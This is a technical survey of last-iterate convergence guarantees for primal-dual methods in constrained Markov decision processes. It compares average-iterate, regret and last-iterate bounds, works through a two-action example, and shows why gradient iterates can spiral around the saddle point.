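# Last-Iterate Convergence Guarantees in Safe Reinforcement Learning

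## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a last-iterate guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the expected total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the reward leaves out, such as keeping a drone inside its track or keeping a network's users connected. The standard formal model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep a second expected quantity above a threshold.

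Algorithms for CMDPs produce a sequence of policies, and most finite-time proofs about them concern the average of that sequence. A last-iterate guarantee concerns the final policy, which is normally the one a user deploys.

### The constrained problem

A CMDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution ρ over starting states, a reward r(s, a) and a utility u(s, a). A policy π gives, in each state, a probability for each action. Running π from a random starting state produces a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on, and the two value functions are expected discounted totals along it:

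V_r(π) = E( Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ) and V_u(π) = E( Σ_t γ^t u(s_t, a_t) ).

The discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1) gives later steps less weight. The problem is to maximise V_r(π) subject to V_u(π) ≥ b. Some authors instead use episodes of H steps without discounting, where H corresponds to 1/(1 − γ). With several constraints, each has its own utility and threshold. A limit on expected cost fits the same form if utility is the negative of cost. The constraint applies to an expectation, so individual runs of a policy that satisfies it can still go badly.

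A CMDP may have no deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, though an ordinary Markov decision process always has one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, give an example with two states, Left and Right. In Left the agent can stay, for reward 0 and utility 0, or cross over, for reward 1 and utility −1. In Right every action brings reward 1 and utility 1. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts, and the expected utility must be at least 0. If the agent starts in Left with probability q, for q between 1/2 and 1, the best policy stays there with probability (2q − 1)/q, which is 2/3 when q = 3/4. The optimal policy therefore has to randomise, and it depends on the starting distribution.

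### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

Lagrangian methods move the constraint into the objective. They attach a non-negative weight λ, the dual variable, to the slack in the constraint:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_u(π) − b).

Suppose an opponent picks λ to make L small. Against a policy that violates the constraint, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ. Against a policy that satisfies it, the opponent can do no better than V_r(π), for instance with λ = 0. Maximising over π the minimum over λ therefore recovers the original problem. Strong duality is the statement that the order does not matter:

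max_π min_λ L(π, λ) = min_λ max_π L(π, λ).

The textbook theorem for convex problems does not apply directly, because V_r is not a concave function of the policy. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, credit the result for CMDPs to Paternain and colleagues (2019). The result is plausible because both values are linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, so the CMDP can be written as a linear programme.

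A saddle point is a pair (π*, λ*) with L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ) for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0. At such a point, changing the policy alone cannot raise L, and changing λ alone cannot lower it. The policy π* solves the constrained problem.

Nearly all the convergence proofs also assume the Slater condition: some policy π̄ satisfies the constraint with a positive margin, V_u(π̄) ≥ b + ξ with ξ > 0. The condition puts a ceiling on λ*. Insert π̄ into the left-hand inequality of the saddle point, and use strong duality to replace L(π*, λ*) by V_r(π*):

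V_r(π̄) + ξλ* ≤ L(π̄, λ*) ≤ V_r(π*), hence λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄))/ξ.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). In the undiscounted case it is at most H/ξ, the form used in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Algorithms use this bound to restrict λ to a finite interval. If a problem is only just feasible, the margin ξ is small and the interval is long. The margin also appears in the constants of the convergence rates.

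### A two-action problem

The smallest problem that shows the difficulty has one state, one step and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and utility 0. Action B has reward 0 and utility 1. The utility must average at least 1/2. If p is the probability of A, then V_r = p and V_u = 1 − p, so

L = p + λ(1/2 − p) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − λ).

The constraint allows p up to 1/2 and the reward favours a large p, so p* = 1/2. The second form of L shows that λ* = 1. The policy "always B" has margin ξ = 1/2 and reward 0, so the Slater bound gives λ* ≤ (1/2 − 0)/(1/2) = 1, which is exact here.

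No fixed weight makes p = 1/2 the only maximiser of L, not even the correct weight, λ* = 1. If the user adds λ*u to the reward and runs an ordinary solver on the sum, both actions score 1, so every p maximises L. The solver may return "always A", which falls short of the required utility by 1/2, or "always B", which gets none of the original reward. Changing the weight slightly does not help, because the only maximiser is "always A" just below 1 and "always B" just above it.

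Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarisation fallacy", taken from earlier work, for the belief that a fixed weight suffices. Because this belief is false, the common practice of tuning a fixed penalty by hand is unreliable. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, point out that an algorithm could reach λ* exactly and choose a policy that maximises L at that weight, yet the policy could still be infeasible. Proving that the dual variable converges therefore does not prove that the policy is feasible.

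### Learning in rounds

Constrained online learning proceeds in rounds t = 1, …, T. In each round the learner chooses a policy π_t, runs it for one episode, sees the rewards and utilities along the trajectory, and updates. In each update, a primal-dual method shifts probability towards actions that score well under r + λu, and raises λ if the constraint was violated or lowers it if there was slack.

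Many of the theorems concern a simpler setting in which the model is known and the algorithm computes V_r and V_u exactly. Each round is then a step of computation, and nobody has to run the intermediate policies. The guarantees keep the same form, but an intermediate policy that violates the constraint does no harm here, whereas it could cause a crash during training on a real vehicle.

Convergence of the last policy requires a fixed problem. If the rewards of A and B in the two-action problem are swapped in even rounds while the utilities stay the same, the best policy is p = 1/2 in odd rounds and p = 0 in even ones, so the policies have no single optimum to approach. If rewards can change arbitrarily and without warning, a learner cannot follow the moving optimum either. Regret, the accumulated shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, is still meaningful when rewards change.

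### The guarantees compared

For a fixed CMDP, the reward gap in round t is g_t = V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t), and the constraint violation is v_t = b − V_u(π_t). The reward gap can be negative because a policy that violates the constraint may get more reward than π*. The constraint violation is negative when the policy's utility exceeds b. The notation (x)⁺ means the larger of x and 0.

| Guarantee | Formula | What it gives for the final policy π_T |
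|---|---|---|
| Average value | (1/T) Σ_t g_t ≤ ε and (1/T) Σ_t v_t ≤ ε | Nothing |
| Mixture policy π̄_T, which draws one of π_1, …, π_T at random for each episode | V_r(π̄_T) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε and V_u(π̄_T) ≥ b − ε | Nothing |
| Sublinear weak regret | Σ_t g_t and Σ_t v_t grow more slowly than T | Nothing |
| Sublinear strong regret | Σ_t (g_t)⁺ and Σ_t (v_t)⁺ grow more slowly than T | Nothing |
| Uniform-PAC | With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε > 0 at once: at most F(ε) rounds have g_t > ε, and at most F(ε) have v_t > ε | Convergence in the limit, with no date |
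| Asymptotic last iterate | g_t → 0 and (v_t)⁺ → 0 | Convergence in the limit, with no date |
| Non-asymptotic last iterate | g_T ≤ ε and v_T ≤ ε for every T ≥ N(ε), with N explicit | ε-optimal from round N(ε) on |
| Safety in every training episode | v_t ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T | Safe, but possibly with poor reward |

The bounds for average value, mixture policy and weak regret are equivalent. If one of the stored policies is drawn at random at the start of an episode and followed to the end, the expected value is the average of the stored policies' values. Dividing the weak regret by T gives the same average.

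Weak regret lets errors cancel, as in a sequence Müller and colleagues describe that alternates between unsafe and over-cautious policies. In the two-action problem, suppose the learner plays "always A" in odd rounds and "always B" in even rounds. Over an even number of rounds, the average reward and average utility are both 1/2, so both weak regrets are exactly zero. But the policy violates the constraint by 1/2 in every second round, and each strong regret equals T/4. The example is plausible because plain primal-dual methods do oscillate. Whether the cancellation matters depends on the application. It is harmless for a monthly energy budget, where only the total counts, but not for driving, where an extra-careful trip does not undo an earlier crash.

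Strong regret rules out such sequences, and since (x)⁺ is never smaller than x, a bound on strong regret also bounds weak regret. Müller and colleagues note that if the strong constraint regret is at most R, then at most R/ε rounds can violate the constraint by ε or more. A policy drawn at random from the past is therefore probably good, but the final policy may not be. Suppose the learner plays the optimal p = 1/2 in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it plays "always A". After 1,024 rounds there have been 11 bad ones, and the strong constraint regret is 5.5, or about 0.005 per round. A random draw from the past picks a bad policy about once in a hundred times. But round 1,024 is one of the bad rounds, so the final policy violates the constraint by 1/2.

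Conversely, last-iterate convergence implies sublinear strong regret, because if the errors of individual rounds tend to zero, so do their averages. But Ding and colleagues object that a purely asymptotic result allows arbitrarily slow convergence and any amount of overshoot in finite time. An explicit N(ε) also gives a rate for the regret, since each of the first N(ε) rounds adds at most a constant and each later round adds at most ε, for a total of order N(ε) + εT. This argument needs a bound on every round after N(ε), because a theorem about round T alone doesn't limit the errors in earlier rounds.

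Uniform-PAC (from "probably approximately correct") is a criterion that Dann and colleagues introduced for episodic problems without constraints in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017). It bounds the number of bad rounds by a function F(ε) for all accuracies ε simultaneously. Kitamura and colleagues extend it to CMDPs and show that it implies convergence with high probability. They also show that if F(ε) grows like ε^-α, strong regret grows like T^(1 − 1/α), up to logarithms. The powers-of-two sequence does not satisfy uniform-PAC because it has infinitely many bad rounds. Uniform-PAC limits how many bad rounds occur but not when they occur, so one may still come very late. A non-asymptotic last-iterate bound gives a round N(ε) after which no bad rounds occur. If a single run satisfies such a bound for every ε with a polynomial N(ε), uniform-PAC follows with F = N.

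Papers disagree about what a last-iterate guarantee requires of "a single run". Müller and colleagues state that their analysis of learning in an unknown CMDP shows last-iterate convergence, but Kitamura and colleagues list the same algorithm as lacking it. The algorithm sets its step size and regularisation from the number of episodes, which is given as an input. A run planned for more episodes ends closer to the optimum, but a run continued indefinitely with fixed settings is not guaranteed to close the remaining gap. Kitamura and colleagues appear to require that guarantee. Several other last-iterate theorems also give only the weaker guarantee that, for an ε fixed in advance, the settings can be chosen so that the policy ends up within ε. That is usually enough for a user with a target accuracy.

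Safety in every training episode implies nothing about reward, since "always B" is perfectly safe and never close to optimal. None of the other guarantees implies this kind of safety. Müller and colleagues argue that no algorithm can achieve it in an unknown CMDP without further assumptions, because the learner cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. In their comparison of methods, Kitamura and colleagues list two linear programming algorithms, OptPress-LP and DOPE, as having zero violation throughout training, but credit neither with last-iterate convergence.

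A last-iterate bound can be used to make the final policy satisfy its constraint exactly. If the final policy violates the constraint by at most ε, the user can train against the threshold b + ε and obtain a policy that meets b. In the two-action problem, this lowers the reward by ε. Ding and colleagues use this method to prove zero violation for the last policy. With an average bound, the same method only makes the average safe, and the sequence may continue to include policies with zero utility.

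### How to read a rate

Theorems of this kind usually state how many iterations suffice for an ε-optimal policy, one whose reward gap and constraint violation are each at most of order ε. Ding and colleagues' regularised method needs on the order of ε^-6 iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies that bound by 64, and going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 multiplies it by a million. Müller and colleagues prove an ε^-10 bound for several constraints, which halving ε multiplies by 1,024. A second method of Ding and colleagues needs on the order of log²(1/ε) iterations, so going from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies its bound by only 4.

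These upper bounds omit constants that can determine which bound is smaller. The constants depend on the discount factor, the Slater margin and sometimes on finer details of the problem. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the constant in the logarithmic bound is potentially unbounded. A smaller exponent guarantees less work only once ε is small enough, and the notation doesn't show how small that is. The bounds can also be loose. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, settings chosen by experiment did better than the ones their theorem prescribes.

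The unit of work differs from paper to paper. Ding and colleagues count gradient-based updates, each with exact values. Lu and colleagues convert earlier results into policy-gradient evaluations, since some methods use many evaluations for each update of λ. Tran and colleagues count episodes of interaction with an unknown environment, and they report an improvement from ε^-14 to ε^-6 for problems with a finite set of states. Ding and colleagues' theorem has the same exponent, but for updates with exact values, which require a known model. A learner without a model has to estimate values by sampling, and the error of a sample average shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of episodes. Replacing the exact values in each of ε^-6 iterations with estimates from ε^-2 episodes would bring the total to ε^-8 episodes, and a proof may need more accurate estimates than that. Kitamura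 and colleagues' uniform-PAC bound, of order ε^-7, is on the number of bad episodes, wherever in training they fall.

### Deployment

Tran and colleagues are motivated by safe robotics, where a robot is deployed with one learned policy. A guarantee for the mixture applies only if the user deploys the mixture, and Lu and colleagues list two drawbacks of doing so. The user must store every policy from training and must draw one at random for each use, so the constraint holds only on average over the draw. In the alternating example, if a manufacturer loads one randomly drawn policy onto each of a thousand machines, about five hundred of them will always take action A.

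The user might test the stored policies and keep the best, but in the alternating example the only candidates are "always A" and "always B", and neither is both feasible and near-optimal. Averaging the action probabilities works there because the problem has a single step, but it can fail in longer ones. Suppose a reward of 1 requires action A twice in a row. An even mixture of "always A" and "always B" earns 1/2 on average, while a policy that picks A with probability 1/2 at each step earns 1/4. Averaging occupancy measures instead gives the right values, but it requires an entry for every state-action pair. Kitamura and colleagues consider optimisation over occupancy measures impractical when the state space is large, and policy averaging impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy.

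## How average-iterate guarantees are proved

The standard proof treats the Lagrangian L as a game between two learners. One chooses policies to make L large, and the other chooses values of λ to make L small. If each learner does almost as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight, the averages of their choices form an approximate saddle point. The proof bounds only sums over all rounds, not any single round.

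### The proof for a convex-concave Lagrangian

Suppose for now that the policy is a point x in a convex set and that L is concave in x as well as linear in λ. Over rounds t = 0, …, T − 1 the learners produce x_t and λ_t. Their regrets against a fixed x and a fixed λ are

R_x = Σ_t [L(x, λ_t) − L(x_t, λ_t)] and R_λ = Σ_t [L(x_t, λ_t) − L(x_t, λ)].

The proof begins by bounding each regret. For the dual learner, a projected gradient step sets λ_{t+1} to the point of an interval [0, C] nearest to λ_t + ηv_t, where η is the step size and v_t is the constraint violation. Projection onto an interval never moves a point further from any λ inside it, so

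(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² − 2η(λ − λ_t)v_t + η²v_t².

The product (λ − λ_t)v_t is exactly the dual learner's regret in round t. Adding the inequalities for all rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

R_λ ≤ (λ_0 − λ)²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ_t v_t².

A step size of order 1/√T balances the two terms and makes R_λ of order √T. Gradient steps on x achieve the same order because a concave function lies below its tangents.

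Adding the two regrets cancels every term L(x_t, λ_t):

Σ_t [L(x, λ_t) − L(x_t, λ)] = R_x + R_λ.

Now let x̄ and λ̄ be the averages of the x_t and the λ_t. Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so L(x̄, λ) is at least the mean of the L(x_t, λ). Since L is linear in λ, the mean of the L(x, λ_t) equals L(x, λ̄). Dividing by T gives

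L(x, λ̄) − L(x̄, λ) ≤ (R_x + R_λ)/T,

which is of order 1/√T. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, describe this averaging step as well known. They prove that two refinements of the gradient step improve the rate for the average to 1/T when L is smooth.

### From the saddle-point gap to the constraint

The last inequality bounds a difference of Lagrangians, and a user wants separate bounds on reward and violation. Take x to be the optimal policy π*. It satisfies the constraint, so L(π*, λ_t) ≥ V_r(π*) in every round. Write ḡ and v̄ for the average reward gap and the average violation, and δ for an upper bound on (R_x + R_λ)/T. Then

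ḡ + λv̄ ≤ δ for every λ in [0, C].

Setting λ = 0 gives ḡ ≤ δ, the bound on reward.

Setting λ = λ* gives no bound on the violation. The saddle-point inequality L(π_t, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) rearranges to g_t + λ*v_t ≥ 0, which holds for every policy. A policy that violates the constraint by v_t can gain up to λ*v_t in extra reward, and at the price λ* the two may cancel exactly. A higher price removes the cancellation. Set λ = C with C > λ*, and subtract the average of g_t + λ*v_t ≥ 0:

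(C − λ*)v̄ ≤ δ, hence v̄ ≤ δ/(C − λ*).

If C is at least 2λ*, the right-hand side is at most 2δ/C. The interval for λ therefore has to extend beyond λ*, even though λ* is the dual learner's target. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) states this requirement as an upper limit U > λ*. Its reduction works with any pair of online learning algorithms that have small regret, not only gradient steps.

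### The mechanism in the two-action problem

The two-action problem shows the averaging without any inequalities. There p_t is the probability of action A and the violation is p_t − 1/2. Without projection, the dual update is λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(p_t − 1/2). Adding the updates from 0 to T − 1 gives

(1/T) Σ_t (p_t − 1/2) = (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT).

This identity holds however the learner chooses the p_t. If λ stays within a fixed range and η is constant, the average violation shrinks like 1/T. The reward gap in each round is 1/2 − p_t, the negative of the violation, so the average gap shrinks at the same rate.

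Suppose the learner plays the best response to the current λ, which is "always A" when λ < 1 and "always B" when λ > 1. With λ_0 = 0.95 and η = 0.2, the learner plays "always A" and λ rises to 1.05, then it plays "always B" and λ falls back to 0.95, and the cycle repeats. The average violation over T steps is at most 1/(2T), yet every policy the learner plays is 1/2 away from the optimal probability.

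The policy learner keeps λ bounded. If it ignored λ and played "always A" in every round, λ would grow by η/2 per round and the average violation would stay at 1/2.

The same identity holds for the violation in any CMDP because the dual update has the same form. Projection at zero can only raise λ, so the identity becomes an upper bound on the average violation as long as λ does not reach its upper limit. A reward guarantee for a problem with a longer horizon requires a separate bound on the policy learner's regret.

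### Why the proof survives in a CMDP

The convex-concave proof uses concavity in x twice, to bound the policy learner's regret and to apply Jensen's inequality. Neither step applies directly here, because V_r is not concave in the policy. In the earlier two-step example, where the agent earns a reward of 1 only by taking action A twice in a row, a policy that picks A with probability p at each step has value p², which is convex.

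The performance-difference lemma replaces the tangent inequality. Let d^π(s) be the discounted frequency with which π visits state s. Let A^π'(s, a) be the advantage of action a under another policy π', meaning the value of taking a once in state s and then following π', minus the value of following π' from the start. Then

V(π) − V(π') = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A^π'(s, a).

In the two-step example, we can compare "always A" with the policy that picks A with probability p. Relative to the second policy, A has an advantage of p − p² at the first step and 1 − p after a first A. "Always A" visits both situations once, and the two advantages add up to 1 − p², which is the difference in value between the policies.

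To bound the regret, we set π = π* and π' = π_t and use the combined signal r + λ_t u. The weights d^π*(s) then come from the optimal policy, so they are the same in every round. Within each state, the remaining term is linear in the action probabilities. The policy learner therefore has a separate linear problem in each state, and its total regret is a weighted sum of the regrets in those problems. The payoffs change between rounds because π_t and λ_t change, but online learning algorithms can handle this.

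Jensen's inequality becomes unnecessary. The theorem averages the values V_r(π_t) and V_u(π_t) directly, and these averages are the values of the mixture policy.

### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, carry out this argument for a method called NPG-PD, which their group introduced in 2020. The policy is a softmax, with one parameter for each state-action pair, and the natural policy gradient step multiplies probabilities:

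π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η_1 A_t(s, a)/(1 − γ)),

where A_t is the advantage under r + λ_t u. An ordinary policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. In the natural gradient those weights cancel, so rarely visited states update at full speed.

Taking logarithms of this update splits the policy learner's regret in a state into two parts. The first is the drop in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between probability distributions, from π* to the current policy. If the initial policy is uniform, these drops sum to at most log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Ding and colleagues bound the second part, which comes from the normalising constants, by how much each update raises V_r + λ_tV_u. These increases also telescope, apart from the changes in λ_t. The policy's step size can therefore stay constant at η_1 = 2 log|A|, and only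 the dual step size, 2(1 − γ)/√T, has to shrink as the number of rounds T grows.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, exact values, and the Slater condition with a known margin ξ. The method keeps λ in [0, 2/((1 − γ)ξ)], twice the Slater bound on λ*. After T rounds,

ḡ ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T) and (v̄)⁺ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, and both hold for any starting distribution. For ordinary projected policy gradients, the same paper proves only a rate of T^(−1/4), with a constant that grows with the numbers of states and actions. That theorem also assumes that the initial policy's reward is at least that of π*.

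The bounds are loose at realistic sizes. With γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10 and the bound on the reward gap is 700/√T. This bound is below 10, the largest possible gap, only when T exceeds 4,900, and it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after 49 million rounds.

Other analyses reach nearly the same rate with different updates. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, shrink both step sizes during the run and prove a rate of log(T)/√T without fixing T in advance. With constant step sizes η, their bound is of order 1/(ηT) + η, and the second term does not shrink as T grows. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) computes a best response to each λ, as in the example above, and needs on the order of ε^-2 rounds.

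### Faster rates for the average

There was reason to expect that 1/√T was the best possible rate. The dual function, D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ), is piecewise linear. In the two-action problem, D(λ) = 1/2 + |1 − λ|/2, which has a kink at its minimum, λ* = 1. The slope is −1/2 below the kink and +1/2 above it, however close λ is to the minimum, so a method that follows the slope overshoots unless its steps shrink. Subgradient methods have a worst-case lower bound of order 1/√T on functions of this kind, and Chen and colleagues considered a faster rate unlikely.

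Later that year, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, proved a rate of log(T)/T by changing both updates. Their method, PMD-PD, works in outer steps k. The policy learner maximises reward plus utility weighted by λ_k + ηv_k instead of λ_k. Since λ_k normally contains ηv_k already, this counts the latest violation twice. The objective also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous policy, so the policy moves gradually instead of jumping between extremes. This penalty does not bias the limit, because it is measured from the previous policy and not from a fixed uniform one. About log K natural gradient steps solve each of the K subproblems accurately enough. The dual update has no upper limit, so the method does not need ξ.

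The averages over K outer steps have errors of order 1/K, and counting the inner steps adds a logarithmic factor. But the bound on the reward gap depends more strongly on the discount factor γ, growing like (1 − γ)^-5 compared with (1 − γ)^-2 for NPG-PD. Ignoring logarithms and numerical constants, the new bound is smaller than NPG-PD's only when T exceeds (1 − γ)^-6, which is a million rounds for γ = 0.9.

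In practice, PMD-PD's advantage may appear much sooner. Liu and colleagues ran both methods on a random CMDP with 20 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.8, using a single inner step. On logarithmic axes, the average reward gap fell with a slope of about −0.5 for NPG-PD and between −0.9 and −1 for PMD-PD. The plots show running averages, so they don't show how the final policies performed.

A faster average rate also reduces the data needed for an average-iterate guarantee. When PMD-PD estimates values from simulated trajectories, it needs on the order of ε^-3 samples, up to logarithmic factors, from a simulator that can start in any state. Ding and colleagues' analysis of NPG-PD gives a bound on the order of ε^-4 trajectories, down from ε^-6 in their 2020 paper.

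### Turning the average into a policy

A bound on average values is useful for deployment only if some policy has those values. The mixture of the stored policies always does, by definition. A user can also try to merge the stored policies into a single policy, but only some merging methods preserve the values.

The method that works averages occupancy measures. Let q_t be the occupancy measure of π_t, and let q̄ be the average of the q_t. A table q is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it is non-negative and satisfies the flow equations

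Σ_a q(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s', a'} P(s|s', a') q(s', a') for every state s,

where P(s|s', a') is the probability of moving from s' to s after action a'. The equations are linear, so q̄ satisfies them too. The corresponding policy is

π̂(a|s) = q̄(s, a) / Σ_{a'} q̄(s, a').

In a state that no stored policy visits, the denominator is zero, and π̂ can take any action. Since values are linear in the occupancy measure, the reward and utility values of π̂ equal the averages over the stored policies.

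The formula averages the policies' action probabilities, weighting each policy by how often it visits the state. A state-by-state average weights every policy equally in every state, so it loses half the mixture's value in the two-step example. In that example, only "always A" reaches the state after a first A, so π̂ picks A there with probability 1. At the start, π̂ picks A with probability 1/2, and its value equals the mixture's. If the reward were a utility with a threshold of 1/2, the mixture and π̂ would satisfy the constraint, but the state-by-state average would violate it by 1/4.

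The notation in some papers hides this distinction. Liu and colleagues write the output of PMD-PD as (1/K) Σ_k π_k, but their theorem bounds the average of the policies' values, so the guarantee covers a mixture of the policies, not their state-by-state average. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that their sum means mixing, because the map from policies to occupancy measures is nonlinear.

Averaging parameters can fail even in a one-step problem. Averaging softmax parameters is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose p in the two-action problem is 0.99 in one round out of three and 0.255 in the other two. The average of p is 1/2, which meets the constraint exactly, but the averaged parameters give p ≈ 0.69, a violation of 0.19. For a neural network, the averaged weights may have no simple relation to the average behaviour.

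| Policy | Has the average values? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Yes | Storage for T policies, and a random draw at each deployment |
| Policy from averaged occupancy measures | Yes | A known model, and a table with an entry for each state-action pair |
| State-by-state average | In general only if the problem has one step | One running average |
| Averaged parameters | No | One running average |

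The occupancy method weakens the objection, made by Lu and colleagues among others, that primal-dual guarantees hold only for an impractical mixture. In a small problem with a known model, the user can keep a running sum of the q_t and discard the policies. Computing each q_t requires solving a linear system with one equation per state, the same size as the system already needed to compute exact values. The result is a single policy that makes a new random choice at each step, so the constraint bound applies to the expected utility of each machine that runs it, not just to the average across machines.

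When the model is estimated, the conversion is exact only for the estimate, and the model's errors add to the reward gap and the constraint violation. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses an estimated model to convert the output of a primal-dual method into one policy.

For large problems, the table is impractical. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves, as an intermediate step, that a policy with the average values exists, but a given neural network may be unable to represent it. Since π̂ is the frequency of the mixture's actions in each state, a user could run the mixture and train a network to imitate those actions, but the theorem does not cover the imitation error.

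### Drawing one policy and keeping it

A simpler approach is to draw one past policy at random and deploy it permanently. In ordinary optimisation this often works because of Markov's inequality. If a non-negative error has mean ε, a random draw exceeds 10ε with probability at most 1/10. The reward gaps and violations in a CMDP can be negative, so the inequality does not apply to them. In the best-response example above, the average violation after an even number of rounds is zero, but half of the policies violate the constraint by 1/2.

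Markov's inequality does apply to g_t + λ*v_t, which is non-negative for every policy and has a mean of order 1/√T under NPG-PD. A random past policy is therefore likely to nearly maximise the Lagrangian at λ*. But in the two-action problem every policy maximises that Lagrangian, including "always A", so a small value of g_t + λ*v_t is no evidence that a policy is feasible.

Algorithms that learn in an unknown CMDP also differ in whether their regret bounds let errors cancel. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares four algorithms from earlier work. The two based on linear programming, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, have sublinear strong regret, in which errors cannot cancel. The known bounds for the two Lagrangian algorithms, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, allow cancellation. In simulations by Müller and colleagues,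 unregularised Lagrangian algorithms failed to achieve sublinear strong regret, which suggests that the limitation is not just in the proofs.

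## Counterexamples and lower bounds for the last iterate

A last-iterate guarantee can be harder to obtain than an average-iterate guarantee in three senses. The final policy may not converge even though the average does, or it may converge at a provably slower rate than the average. In other cases, the best proof so far gives a slower rate for the final policy, but no known lower bound rules out a faster one. Most of the evidence comes from two-player zero-sum games. A one-step CMDP is such a game between the policy and λ, so some lower bounds for games carry over directly to CMDPs.

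### Gradient steps on the two-action problem

The best-response learner of the previous section jumps between extreme policies, so the size of its jumps might seem to be the cause of the trouble. Small gradient steps fail too. Write x = p − 1/2 and y = λ − 1. Then L = 1/2 − xy, and the saddle point is x = y = 0. A simultaneous gradient step moves p up the slope of L and λ down it, both from the current point:

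x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t and y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_t.

Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms:

x_{t+1}² + y_{t+1}² = (1 + η²)(x_t² + y_t²).

The pair (p, λ) circles the saddle point and moves further away at every step. With η = 0.1, a run that starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 1 takes about 63 steps to complete one circuit. After 32 steps p is 0.383, which is over-cautious. After 63 steps λ is almost back to its starting value, so by the telescoping identity the average of p is within 0.0001 of 1/2. But the current p is 0.637, so the last policy misses the utility threshold by 0.137, compared with 0.1 for the first policy.

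No choice of step sizes fixes this, since every factor 1 + η² is greater than 1. With η = 1/√T, the step size that suits the proof for the average iterate, the distance to the saddle point grows by a factor of about 1.65 over T steps, however large T is. The spiral eventually reaches p = 0 or p = 1, and clipping p there leaves the pair at least 1/2 away from the saddle point. Alternating the updates, so that λ is updated using the new p, stops the growth, but the pair still doesn't converge. It stays on the same ellipse because x² + y² − ηxy is constant.

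The natural policy gradient also moves away from the solution. In this problem it changes the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), by −ηy_t, while λ changes by ηx_t as before. A natural measure of distance for this method is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π* to π_t plus y_t²/2. This sum is strictly convex in the log-odds and y, and its gradient, (x_t, y_t), is perpendicular to the step (−ηy_t, ηx_t). A strictly convex function rises in any direction in which its slope is zero, so every step increases the distance unless the pair is already at the saddle point. If the two step sizes differ, the same argument works with different weights on the two terms. The last iterate of NPG-PD therefore does not converge to the solution on this two-action problem, although the method has a proven 1/√T rate for its average.

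### The missing contraction

The average proof starts from an inequality for the distance to a fixed point. Adding the inequalities for the two learners, and taking the fixed point to be a saddle point (x*, λ*), gives

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t − 2ηG_t + η²S_t, with G_t = L(x*, λ_t) − L(x_t, λ*).

Here D_t is the squared distance to the saddle point and S_t is the squared length of the gradient. The terms η²S_t increase the distance. In the proof for the average iterate, they add up to at most a constant times η²T over T rounds, so dividing by ηT leaves an error of order η. A proof for the last iterate needs the distance to shrink at every step, or at least not grow back, so G_t has to outweigh ηS_t/2.

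The definition of a saddle point guarantees only that G_t is not negative. In the two-action problem, G_t is zero everywhere because L equals 1/2 whenever p = 1/2 or λ = 1. The gradient step points in the direction (−y, x), which is perpendicular to the direction of the solution, (−x, −y), so a step of any length ends farther from the solution.

If the Lagrangian also contained the curvature terms −τx²/2 + τy²/2, then G_t would equal τD_t/2, and small enough steps would shrink D_t by a constant factor each time. Regularisation adds curvature of this kind, whereas optimistic gradients change the direction of the step.

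The failure occurs only when the constraint is binding. If the reward-maximising policy strictly satisfies the constraint, λ falls to zero and stays there, and the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient on the reward. The iterates circle when the constraint forces the optimal policy to randomise, so that this policy is not the only maximiser of L at λ*.

### Minimisation with one learner

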